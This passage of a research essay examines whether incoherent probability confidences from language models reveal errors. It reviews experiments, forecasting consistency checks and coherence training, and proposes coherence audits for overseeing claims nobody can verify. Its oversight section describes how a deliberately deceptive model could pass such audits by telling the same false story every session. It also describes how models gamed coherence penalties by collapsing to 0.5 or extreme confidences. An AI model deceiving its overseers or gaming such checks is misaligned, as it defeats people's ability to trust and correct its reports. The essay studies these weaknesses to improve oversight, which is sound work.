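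A third test is to compare the accuracy of joint answers with that of projected ones. Projection makes separate answers coherent by geometry alone, without re-estimating the shares. If the joint answers are no more accurate than the projected ones, asking jointly probably only made the answers coherent.

The existing evidence is mixed. In Kotawala's experiment with the listed alternatives, each model gave only one number, so it had no earlier answer of its own to match. The distance from coherence still fell by more than half, which suggests that knowing the alternatives changes the judgment itself. Support theory predicts this too, since people neglect rival explanations less when someone names them. But a model that sees four alternatives may simply start near one quarter for each, which could also explain the drop.

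Other results suggest that seeing the related questions is not enough to make a model coherent. Jev became no more coherent when Li and colleagues put all their questions about an item in one request. In the election experiment, GPT-5's probabilities for two rival candidates added up almost perfectly, but it still often broke the conjunction rule. A model would do this if it fitted its numbers together when the sum was obvious and otherwise judged each claim more or less separately. A model can also combine reasoning with fitting. GPT-OSS-120B could have thought carefully about the four ranges and then added their probabilities to get those of the other ten events, as a sensible human forecaster would.

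### Why a list is easier than prose

The 14 events are an unusually easy set to keep coherent. Once a model has assigned probabilities to three of the ranges, the fourth must bring the total to 1, and the probability of every other event is the sum of the probabilities of its ranges. The prompt also defines the ranges exactly, labels each question and calls for only numbers. Andrews and Sarkar reported the near-perfect result for one share on one day. Four days would give 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, and three probabilities would no longer determine the rest.

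A long answer rarely states how its claims are related. If one paragraph gives the silting a confidence of 0.80 and another includes the claim that "ships could no longer enter the harbour when the charter lapsed in 1390", the model has to detect that the second claim may depend on the first. The two claims may be worded differently and separated by pages of unrelated claims.

The model also writes some confidences before the claims that conflict with them come up. Suppose it gives silting a 0.70 probability of being the main cause in the second paragraph, and plague first comes up in the ninth. It can then give plague at most 0.30 without becoming incoherent, however strong the evidence for plague is. A person would go back and revise the second paragraph, but a model can do that only if it drafts the answer first or is allowed to correct what it has written.

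The confidences shown in one answer may not come from one response. Many scoring methods use a separate call for each extracted claim, so the model produces each number without the others in its context. The encouraging result for joint questions does not apply to these numbers. The better comparison is with the separate sessions, in which the 15 models' arbitrage profits differed by a factor of nearly 100.

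## Whether incoherence reveals error

When the confidences in an answer are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong. It is harder to tell how large the errors are, which confidence to correct, and whether incoherent answers are less accurate than coherent ones.

### A minimum on error but no maximum

Let p be a model's set of confidences and t the truth values, with 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. The truth values are themselves coherent, because a probability distribution that puts all its weight on the actual case produces them. The coherent set nearest to p therefore cannot be farther away than t is:

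distance from p to the nearest coherent set ≤ distance from p to t.

For the port, the Euclidean distance to the nearest coherent set was 0.177, so the total squared error of the five confidences must be at least 0.177², or about 0.03. This minimum is too low to be of much use, because the confidences are far enough from 0 and 1 that their total squared error is at least 0.39 in every possible case.

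The argument is more informative if we replace the truth values with the probabilities that the evidence supports, because a confidence of 0.70 in a false claim may have been reasonable. If the evidence supports a coherent set of probabilities, p is also at least as far from that set as from the nearest coherent one. The port's arbitrage profit of 0.10 then means that at least one of the five confidences differs by at least 0.10 from the probability the evidence supports, whatever the evidence is.

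Coherence doesn't limit how wrong an answer can be, since a coherent answer can be certain of the wrong cause. But incoherence might be a sign of errors much larger than the minimum it implies. To test this, researchers need questions whose correct probabilities they know.

### Seven models on questions with known probabilities

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put such questions to seven models. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the accuracy of careful and careless sources, the share of sources that are careful, and each source's record. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. A model can also reach this number in steps, by judging whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful:

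0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Here 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless.

Potash asked for the direct probability and for each part in separate calls, then combined the parts by the law of total probability. The gap between the direct and combined probabilities is their difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model answered 0.40 directly but its parts combined to 0.307, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash left out questions with correct answers below 0.1 or above 0.9, because confidences near 0 or 1 would have agreed too easily.

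A gap can come from unstable answers as well as from inconsistent judgments. Suppose three wordings of one question give gaps of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, while three wordings of another give 0.40, −0.45 and 0.05. Ignoring sign, the average gap is 0.30 for both questions. With signs included, the second question's gaps average zero, so averaging over wordings would remove the inconsistency. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and used the variation between them to estimate the rewording noise. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third from the average squared gap. The square root of the remainder is the persistent gap.

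| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Correlation of gap with error | Rebuilt figure closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 49% |
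| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 44% |

The mean gap ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap, but more of Gemini's seems to have persisted across wordings, so asking Gemini again would help less. The estimates of the persistent gap are rough because each model had only 83 comparisons. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions but had a few large gaps, which squaring weights more heavily.

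The models did worst on questions that resemble a long answer. Each claim combined several linked statements, for example that a publisher is headquartered in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about the Cold War. Potash used invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. When the prompt described the reliability of the sources only in words, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On fault-diagnosis questions that also used only words, the mean gaps were 0.08 and 0.11, so turning words like "usually" into numbers was not the main difficulty.

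No single correction would have removed the gaps. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its rebuilt ones and Gemini's were lower, but for both models the direction varied from question to question. Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence either. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. When the same model reasoned longer on one wording of a question than on another, its answers were no more coherent.

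### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Within every model, larger gaps came with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was about two to five times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was below 0.1, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps that large and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If a is the error of the direct answer and b the error of the rebuilt one, with plus or minus signs, then

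gap = a − b, and so |gap| ≤ |a| + |b|.

Because the two figures should be equal, a gap of 0.5 between them means that at least one is off by 0.25 or more. Potash points out that this minimum-error guarantee makes the correlation partly mechanical.

If a and b were independent and followed the same bell curve, the mechanical part would be a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the size of the gap and the size of a. But the two errors are probably not independent, because a model that gives a source too much weight will probably do so in both its direct and its rebuilt answers. Shared error cancels out of the gap, so if a and b had a correlation of 0.5, the mechanical part would fall to about 0.17.

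The rest may come largely from mixing easy and hard questions. The average error of the direct answers was 0.09 when the prompt stated every probability and 0.69 when it used only words. The gaps were also generally larger on the questions in words. A large gap would then partly be a sign that the question was hard, which is useful only if the user didn't already know it.

Small gaps didn't guarantee accuracy. When the gap was below 0.1, the direct answers still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error came from the vague wording, since the correct answer depended on the exact number Potash meant by words like "usually".

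### Whether to believe the whole or the parts

In Potash's tests, a figure built up step by step was closer to the truth than a direct judgment in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Using the step-by-step figure lowered Gemini's average error from 0.73 to 0.66 but raised Haiku's from 0.50 to 0.64. Where the two figures differed by more than 0.5, the step-by-step figure was closer in 64% of Gemini's 25 cases and 28% of Haiku's 32.

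In some cases the parts of an answer were plainly better than the whole. One question gave the results of charging 300 batteries quickly or slowly, and asked for the probability that a battery would keep most of its capacity if charged quickly, whichever production line it came from. GLM answered 0.375, the share of quickly charged batteries that had kept most of their capacity. But technicians had used quick charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, which tolerated it better. GLM also gave the right figure for each line, and these combine to the correct answer, 0.275.

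*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (July 2026) reports a more general advantage from estimating the parts separately. The researchers repeatedly split a population into smaller groups, asked models for an estimate for each, and combined the estimates in proportion to the groups' weights. The results often matched data from real people better than the models' direct estimates for the whole population. The researchers call this the "macro fallacy" and suggest that models contain information about the groups that doesn't reliably inform their answers about the population.

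The two results are compatible, because the parts were of different kinds. Suppose a rebuilt figure is

D = w × a + (1 − w) × b,

where w is the weight of one part, and a and b are now the estimates for the two parts. An error of e in the weight changes D by e × (a − b). For the textile plant, a and b differ by 0.26, so overstating the probability that the Gazette is careful by 0.20 would make D too low by about 0.05. The models had to infer such weights from the evidence, and DeepSeek's largest errors were in the weights. Population shares are often well known, so a group estimate may have no comparable error in its weights.

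Splitting a population into many groups also lets errors cancel. If the estimates for eight equally large groups are each off by about 10 percentage points, independently, their average will be off by only about 3.5 points. But if they are all 10 points too high, the average will be too. Potash's questions had only two or three parts, and all the parts depended on the same evidence, so errors had less chance to cancel.

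Most claims in the answer about the port are more like Potash's questions. A historian trying to rebuild the probability that the harbour silted up before 1380 would first need the probability that early silting was the main cause, which is at least as hard to judge. The gap between the original and rebuilt figures is a reason to check both, but not to prefer the rebuilt one.

### Using rival claims to lower confidence

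Incoherence may be more informative when it comes from a bias whose direction researchers can predict. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models become suggestible when they know little about a subject, so that presenting them with a claim raises their confidence in it. A model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give a confidence of 0.60 to each of two birth years, 1980 and 1990.

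The DINCO method assumes that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every rival claim by about the same factor. If exactly one of the rival claims is true, the uninflated confidences add up to 1, so the inflated total equals the factor. Dividing each confidence by that total removes the inflation. With two rival years at 0.60, the total is 1.20 and each confidence falls to 0.50. If a third year also received 0.60, each would fall to 0.33.

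To apply this to a claim c, DINCO has the model generate rival versions of it and give a confidence in each separately. The corrected confidence is

confidence in c / max(1, confidence in c + w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the confidences in the rivals. The weights w₁ to wₙ come from a small model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They reduce the influence of rivals that repeat each other or do not really contradict c. DINCO then averages the result with a confidence obtained by sampling.

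A test on 1,000 trivia questions supports the idea behind the method. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered wrongly, its total confidence in its answer and the rival answers was higher on average than when it answered correctly, so a high total is a sign of error. But the total was close to 0 for many wrong answers, which suggests that the model's confidences reflected its lack of knowledge, so a low total doesn't show that an answer is correct.

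Wang and Stengel-Eskin also had two small models write biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They measured calibration error by grouping claims with similar confidences and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that were true. They also measured how often a true claim received more confidence than a false one:

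| Confidence method | Calibration error, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, Gemma-3-4B | True claim ranked higher, Qwen3-8B | True claim ranked higher, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the claim is true | 0.433 | 0.527 | 63% | 68% |
| Sampling alone | 0.162 | 0.197 | 77% | 79% |
| DINCO | 0.076 | 0.172 | 77% | 79% |

DINCO greatly reduced the calibration error, but it was no better than sampling at telling true claims from false ones. Dividing by the rivals without sampling raised the ranking figures only from 63% to 68% for Qwen and from 68% to 73% for Gemma. So in these biographies, incoherence was a good guide to how much to lower confidence overall, but a weaker guide to which claims were wrong.

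The correction also depends on finding genuine rivals. On the trivia questions, Qwen's uncorrected calibration error was 0.240. Dividing each confidence by the total for the answer and its rivals lowered the error to 0.171, but without the weights that discount overlapping or compatible rivals, it rose to 0.358. The method cannot correct a wrong answer given with full confidence either. If a model assigns a confidence of 1 to one wrong birth year and 0 to all the others, the total is 1, so the division leaves its confidence unchanged.

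Asking about related claims can also test how robust an answer is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a model may give the same correct answer every time, yet change it after mild interference from other text in the prompt. Answers that were consistent with the model's answers to related questions were more resistant.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

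Forecasting allows a direct comparison of incoherence with error, since events eventually show which forecasts were right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models from 2024, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They also built groups of logically related questions, put each question to the models separately, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers.

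They then compared the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores, for which lower is better. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within its bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
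| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show whether a model's inconsistent forecasts are its worst ones. Part of the connection comes from better models being both more accurate and more consistent, which may also explain the similar tendency Andrews and Sarkar found. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined. The check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly, but it was the best of ten checks compared on fewer than fifteen forecasters, so its advantage may partly be luck.

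Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making forecasts consistent would make them more accurate. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini one or more related questions, found consistent probabilities close to its answers, and kept the new probability for the original question. It could repeat the process using the adjusted forecasts. The model's Brier score on the news questions was 0.185 before any adjustment:

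| Relation enforced | Brier score after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule made the forecasts less accurate, and the other gains were small. Enforcing the negation rule also made the model worse on other checks. After four rounds, its average violation of the negation rule had fallen from 0.036 to 0.004, but its average violation of the bounds on "A and B" had risen from 0.006 to 0.035.

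Projection is guaranteed to reduce the total error over all the related claims, but it can increase the error on one of them. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to a claim and 0.40 to its negation, and projection changes these to 0.70 and 0.30. If the claim is true, the total squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.18, but the error on the claim itself rises from 0.04 to 0.09. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question, so their result does not contradict the guarantee. If GPT-4o-mini judged negated questions less well than plain ones, mixing the two would make its answers to the plain ones worse. The small gain from rewording could come simply from averaging two noisy answers to the same question.

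Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. A model that gives every question 50% passes the checks on rewording, negation and total probability.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Psychologists have used coherence to decide whose judgments to trust when nobody knows the answer. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose probabilities needed less adjustment. The weighted averages were up to 30% more accurate than simple averages.

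In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data to find out why. The 58 students had judged statements on 60 topics, for instance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who knows the answer will give these statements probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, which are coherent even if they have never thought about the laws of probability. Someone who is guessing may well give numbers that don't add up. Collins and colleagues made everyone's answers coherent before weighting them, so any further gain had to come from the weights. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%.

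They found a larger reduction, of up to 38.0%, in experiments in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about two species of turtle from given statistics. The correct answers followed from the laws of probability, so a person who applied the laws properly was both coherent and right. A historical question about a port is more like the questions about the moon, where coherence is only a sign of knowledge.

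Coherence on one topic was a weak guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small at best. If the same is true of language models, incoherent dates for the harbour are a reason to doubt the answer's other claims about the harbour, but little reason to doubt its claims about the town's population.

The method also gave extra weight to some people who knew nothing. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% every time, which happened to be coherent. Under the heaviest weighting, larger groups could do worse than smaller ones because they were more likely to include one of these people.

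The approach has also worked outside student samples. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Making the estimates coherent improved accuracy, and weighting people by their likely credibility improved it further. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel and colleagues found that making professional intelligence analysts' probabilities coherent improved their accuracy.

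Coherence was a better sign of knowledge when the students judged related statements far apart. If the statements about Armstrong and Aldrin came one after the other, a student who knew nothing about the moon landing could still make the numbers add up. Dozens of questions in between made that much harder, but a student who knew the answer remained coherent without trying. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about rival claims separately for the same reason, because a model given them together can make its confidences coherent by simple arithmetic. Asking for all the confidences in one response may therefore make them more coherent while removing some of the evidence that they are wrong.

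## Coherence checking as oversight of claims nobody can verify

A historian who has no idea when the harbour silted up can still see that a date before 1380 is also before 1400. Incoherent confidences might therefore help people oversee models on subjects where they cannot tell true claims from false ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. Overseers cannot check some of the claims that models make.
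2. They can check how these claims are related.
3. The truth values of related claims are always coherent, and so are the probabilities that the evidence supports.
4. Incoherent confidences therefore contain at least one fault.
5. Faulty answers tend to contain incoherent confidences.
6. This remains so after developers train models to be coherent.

If all this is right, overseers can use coherence to find faults in claims they cannot verify. The main doubts are whether faulty answers tend to be incoherent and whether training would change that.

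### Early checks on systems that outplay people

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of oversight for models that are better than people at a task. They began with chess, where such systems already existed. Nobody can say exactly how good a chess position is, but anyone who knows the rules can see that turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change how good it is if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

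Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change their value. The engine's ratings of the original and changed boards differed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of those 180, at least one of the two ratings must have been badly wrong.

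Large failures became harder to find as the engine got stronger. Letting it search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that evolved positions to provoke failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling. Overseers of very capable models may therefore have to search for incoherence deliberately.

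Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation missed a total of 1 by more than 0.2 in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A). It strongly violated the rule in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. Harder checks may thus remain useful after models have learned to pass easy ones.

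In a third test, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions. A decision to keep a suspect in jail is hard to check, because a jailed suspect has no chance to reoffend. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. These decisions seem obviously mistaken, given the rule that a worse record should never help a suspect. But that rule is a judgment about law, and a violation proves a fault with certainty only when it breaks the laws of probability or the logical relations between claims.

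### Which relations people can check

Chess and medieval dates are favourable examples, because the relations between claims are much easier to check than the claims themselves. In an answer about advanced mathematics, nobody may be able to tell whether one claim implies another without solving the whole problem. Overseers then cannot check the relations, for the same reason that they cannot check the claims.

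Overseers can partly avoid this difficulty by adding claims of their own. They can negate any clear claim, and usually reword it or make it less precise, without knowing whether it is true. A reader who has never heard of the port can still ask about "the harbour did not silt up before 1380". These additions work on almost any subject but reveal only a narrow range of faults, so a model that has wrongly dismissed plague can still pass every check based on them.

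A violation also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model's judgment of the port or in the way researchers obtained the confidences. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* suggests testing whether confidences stay the same under rewording. If they do but are still incoherent, the fault is more likely in the judgment. In either case, the incoherence is a problem for a user who needs to act on the probabilities.

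### An audit of the answer about the port

Suppose the historian wants to know which parts of the answer to doubt. A language model first extracts claims C1 to C5 and words each so that it makes sense by itself. The historian then compares the list with the answer. If the list omits plague and the later date, the audit will not reveal either conflict.

Next, the historian needs the relations between the claims, which a model can suggest by comparing every pair: C2 implies C1, C1 implies C5, and the three causes exclude each other. Comparing pairs can't show that the causes cover every possibility, but mutual exclusion is enough to require that their probabilities total at most 1. The historian should confirm each relation before using it, because a wrong one can create a false conflict.

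The historian then adds the negation of each claim, which makes ten claims in all. A program asks the model that wrote the answer about each claim in three wordings, using a fresh session each time. Every session identifies the port and the decline but leaves out the other claims and their confidences, because the model might otherwise adjust its numbers to be consistent with them.

A large conflict between a model's confidences is also a reason to inspect the software that measures them. In experiments by Dragonevskiy, one of the answer options was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the software read many answers the wrong way round. A filter meant to exclude unusable replies missed the error because the replies looked normal. Dragonevskiy discovered it by comparing the model's confidences in the same claim across question formats.

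Suppose the average replies match the confidences in the original answer, and the confidences in each claim and its negation add up to 1. The linear program finds an arbitrage profit of 0.10 and places its bets on C2, C3 and C4. Since this profit reflects only the worst conflict, the program should run again without those claims. It then finds the conflict between the dates, with a profit of 0.025.

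The historian has to decide whether these conflicts are larger than the noise. If a confidence varies by about 0.06 from one wording to another, the average of three wordings varies by about 0.035. If the confidences vary independently, the total for the three causes then varies by about 0.06, so an excess of 0.30 is very unlikely to be noise. The difference between the confidences for the two dates varies by about 0.05, as much as the conflict, so the historian should ask about the dates again before drawing any conclusion.

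Finally, the three claims about causes go to a person. Even if nobody can verify them, the person can ask whether "main cause" meant the same thing in all three, request the evidence for each, or pay for a sediment core that would settle part of the question. Many claims are expensive but possible to verify, and the audit helps people choose which ones to spend money on. If a claim is impossible to verify, they can decline to rely on it.

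The computing is cheap. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 separate calls to GPT-6.1 Sol and about $70 for the same number of calls to Grok 4.7. At those rates, the audit would cost roughly:

| | 5 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to find relations, one for each pair | 10 | 780 |
| Calls for confidences, including negations and three wordings | 30 | 240 |
| Cost with GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | $2.60 |
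| Cost with Grok 4.7 | $1.80 | $45 |

The historian's time will usually cost more. Confirming the relations among forty claims could take hours, and investigating the conflicts could take longer.

### A false account can be coherent

The audit would pass an answer that was certain plague had ruined the port and denied that the harbour ever silted up, even if silting was the real cause. As Dragonevskiy puts it, "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books", where "logical books" are Dutch books that use only logical relations.

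This is a serious objection because many false accounts come from sources that are consistent. If a forged chronicle gives plague as the cause throughout, a model that learned about the port from it could give perfectly coherent confidences. A model deliberately misleading its users could also answer every question as if the plague story were true. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks might help expose lies, because they assume consistency is easier when telling the truth. This is plausible for a person who has to remember what they said, but a model can stay consistent without remembering its earlier answers if it follows the same false story in every session.

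Philosophers have debated a related question about beliefs, although they use "coherence" more broadly to mean how well beliefs fit together and support one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many who think coherence justifies beliefs also think it indicates truth. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely that they are all true. In *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), Merricks accepts their proof but defends the view they attacked.

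The port example illustrates the proof. Suppose the answer claims that the harbour silted up before 1380 and that large ships were unloading in the town in 1385. These claims seem to conflict. The model could add that the town had built an outer quay in deeper water, which would explain how both could be true. The three claims make a better story than the original two, but they cannot be more likely to all be true, because the added claim could also be false. A long answer that explains every apparent conflict may therefore be more convincing but less likely to be entirely correct.

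A defender of coherence can reply that readers usually care about particular claims. *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) argues that Klein and Warfield's result does not count against the philosopher Laurence BonJour's coherence theory, once it is clear what leading to truth would require. If archaeologists had found the outer quay, their evidence would make the early date easier to believe. But if the model merely invented the quay to make its story coherent, the early date would be no better supported than before.

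Agreement supports a claim when it comes from sources that are at least partly independent. Suppose early silting has a probability of 0.20, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent report doubles them:

| Reports of early silting | If the sources are independent | If later sources copy the first |
|---|---|---|
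| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The sources must also have some reliability of their own. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* measures reliability on a scale from 0, for sources that report at random, to 1, for sources that always tell the truth. If reliability were 0, any number of agreeing reports would leave the probability at 0.20.

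Coherence is not a general guide to truth, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Erik Olsson argued against such a link in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001) and the book *Against Coherence* (2005). Olsson's book and *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, contain related impossibility results. Roughly, these results show that no measure of how well claims fit together can guarantee that a better-fitting set is more probable, even when the sources meet those conditions and are otherwise alike.

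Agreement among the claims in one model's answer is much weaker evidence than agreement among a group of witnesses, because all the claims come from one source. Asking the same model again in fresh sessions doesn't solve this problem, because a false story learned in training will turn up in every session. Asking models from different companies may give some independence, but less than the same number of independent witnesses would if the models learned from the same texts.

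The objection rules out treating a passed audit as proof that an answer is true, but it is much weaker against the use of failed audits. If the three causes exclude each other and their confidences add up to 1.30, at least one of those confidences must be wrong, however many sources there were.

### Why catching some errors is useful

An audit can be useful even if it misses most errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a serious fault, and the audit flags 40% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 80 faulty answers and 80 sound ones. An overseer with time to investigate 160 answers would find 80 faulty ones by checking those the audit flagged, compared with about 32 by choosing answers at random.

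Passing the audit would be weak evidence that an answer is sound. Of the 840 answers that passed, 120 would still be faulty, so the chance of a fault would fall only from 20% to about 14%. If overseers stopped reading those answers carefully, the audit could do more harm than good.

This benefit depends entirely on finding violations more often in faulty answers than in sound ones. Potash's correlations between incoherence and error support that assumption for seven recent models. Dragonevskiy reports an example in the older Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's median arbitrage profit on pairs of related claims, which can be at most 0.50, was close to zero for the capitals of countries but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy attributes the difference to the model's uncertainty about the heights and lengths.

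By contrast, the still smaller Qwen2.5-3B had a median profit of at most 0.001 on every kind of fact, but almost all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. Such extreme confidences can completely hide a model's ignorance, so an audit should always report how widely the confidences vary.

Overseers can strengthen the audit by including claims they can verify. Suppose a sediment core shows that the harbour silted up between 1380 and 1400. Only two of the seven possible cases remain, one where plague was the main cause and one where something else was. C1 and C2 must now have a confidence of 0, and C5 must have 1. The answer that denied any silting is no longer coherent with what the historian knows. But a false account that accepts the new date and blames plague would still pass. False accounts like this one, which agree with everything people can check, are the most dangerous.

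### Training models to be coherent

Developers could use the same measurements in training. Dragonevskiy gives a reason ordinary training to predict text may not be enough. Suppose half the texts about the port come from scholars who blame silting and half from guidebooks that deny it. Formal wording is more typical of the scholars. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give silting a confidence of 0.70 when asked formally and 0.30 when asked casually.

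Both numbers are correct as predictions of text, but a user's style is not evidence about a medieval port. A bettor could buy a ticket at 30 cents, sell one at 70 cents and gain 40 cents whatever the truth is. Dragonevskiy proves that neither more data of this kind nor a larger model would close the gap, because the training never compares the two answers. The proof covers only training to predict text, and chatbots get further training that may narrow or widen the gap.

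Andrews suggests adding the arbitrage profit to training as a penalty. Developers wouldn't need correct answers, only groups of questions with known logical relations. A second model could search for questions that expose incoherence. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other training signals and doesn't report a training experiment.

Matta, Naphade and Zou applied a similar idea in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, under the name "reinforcement learning from exploitation". They penalized a model for confidences open to a Dutch book, using four templates of related questions. The model became more coherent than one trained to reduce the squared error of its confidences, both on questions like those used in training and on different ones. This comparison measures coherence, so a model could do better on it without knowing more about the world.

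Dragonevskiy's September 2026 experiments also measured accuracy. The main ones used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Some copies learned only to answer factual questions. Others also received a penalty equal to the best bettor's profit when they gave incoherent confidences to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in two question formats. Dragonevskiy then tested both groups on new facts and on problems that required chaining comparisons, such as working out that A is higher than C because A is higher than B and B is higher than C.

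| Training | Median profit on negations | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment, facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment, facts and penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment, facts, penalty and calibration term | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negations, but two of the four runs collapsed and did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a confidence of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme confidences that agreed with each other but were only weakly related to the truth. Both patterns are coherent, so the penalty did not discourage them.

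The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalized the squared error of the confidences on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for a stable result that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two missed it narrowly. The calibration term may not explain all of the improvement, because in this experiment Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on separate test questions, which could have rescued some runs that collapsed late.

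The method was less stable on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Small follow-up tests with a weaker penalty or a stronger calibration term did not collapse. In all these experiments, the coherence penalty depended on something else to keep the confidences consistent with the facts.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design from the research organisation LawZero, called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, would learn to give the probabilities that a reasoner using Bayes' rule would reach from a fixed set of data. The data would distinguish facts from reports of facts. For example, a sentence in a chronicle would enter as "the chronicler wrote in 1391 that silt had closed the harbour". The Predictor would treat whether silt had closed the harbour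 as unknown and assign it a probability.

A second part, the Explainer, would suggest unknown facts that might account for the data, such as early silting or a forged chronicle. The Predictor would assign each a probability and could use them to reach its final answer. If the stated reasons did not support the answer, their probabilities would conflict with the answer's, and training would penalize this.

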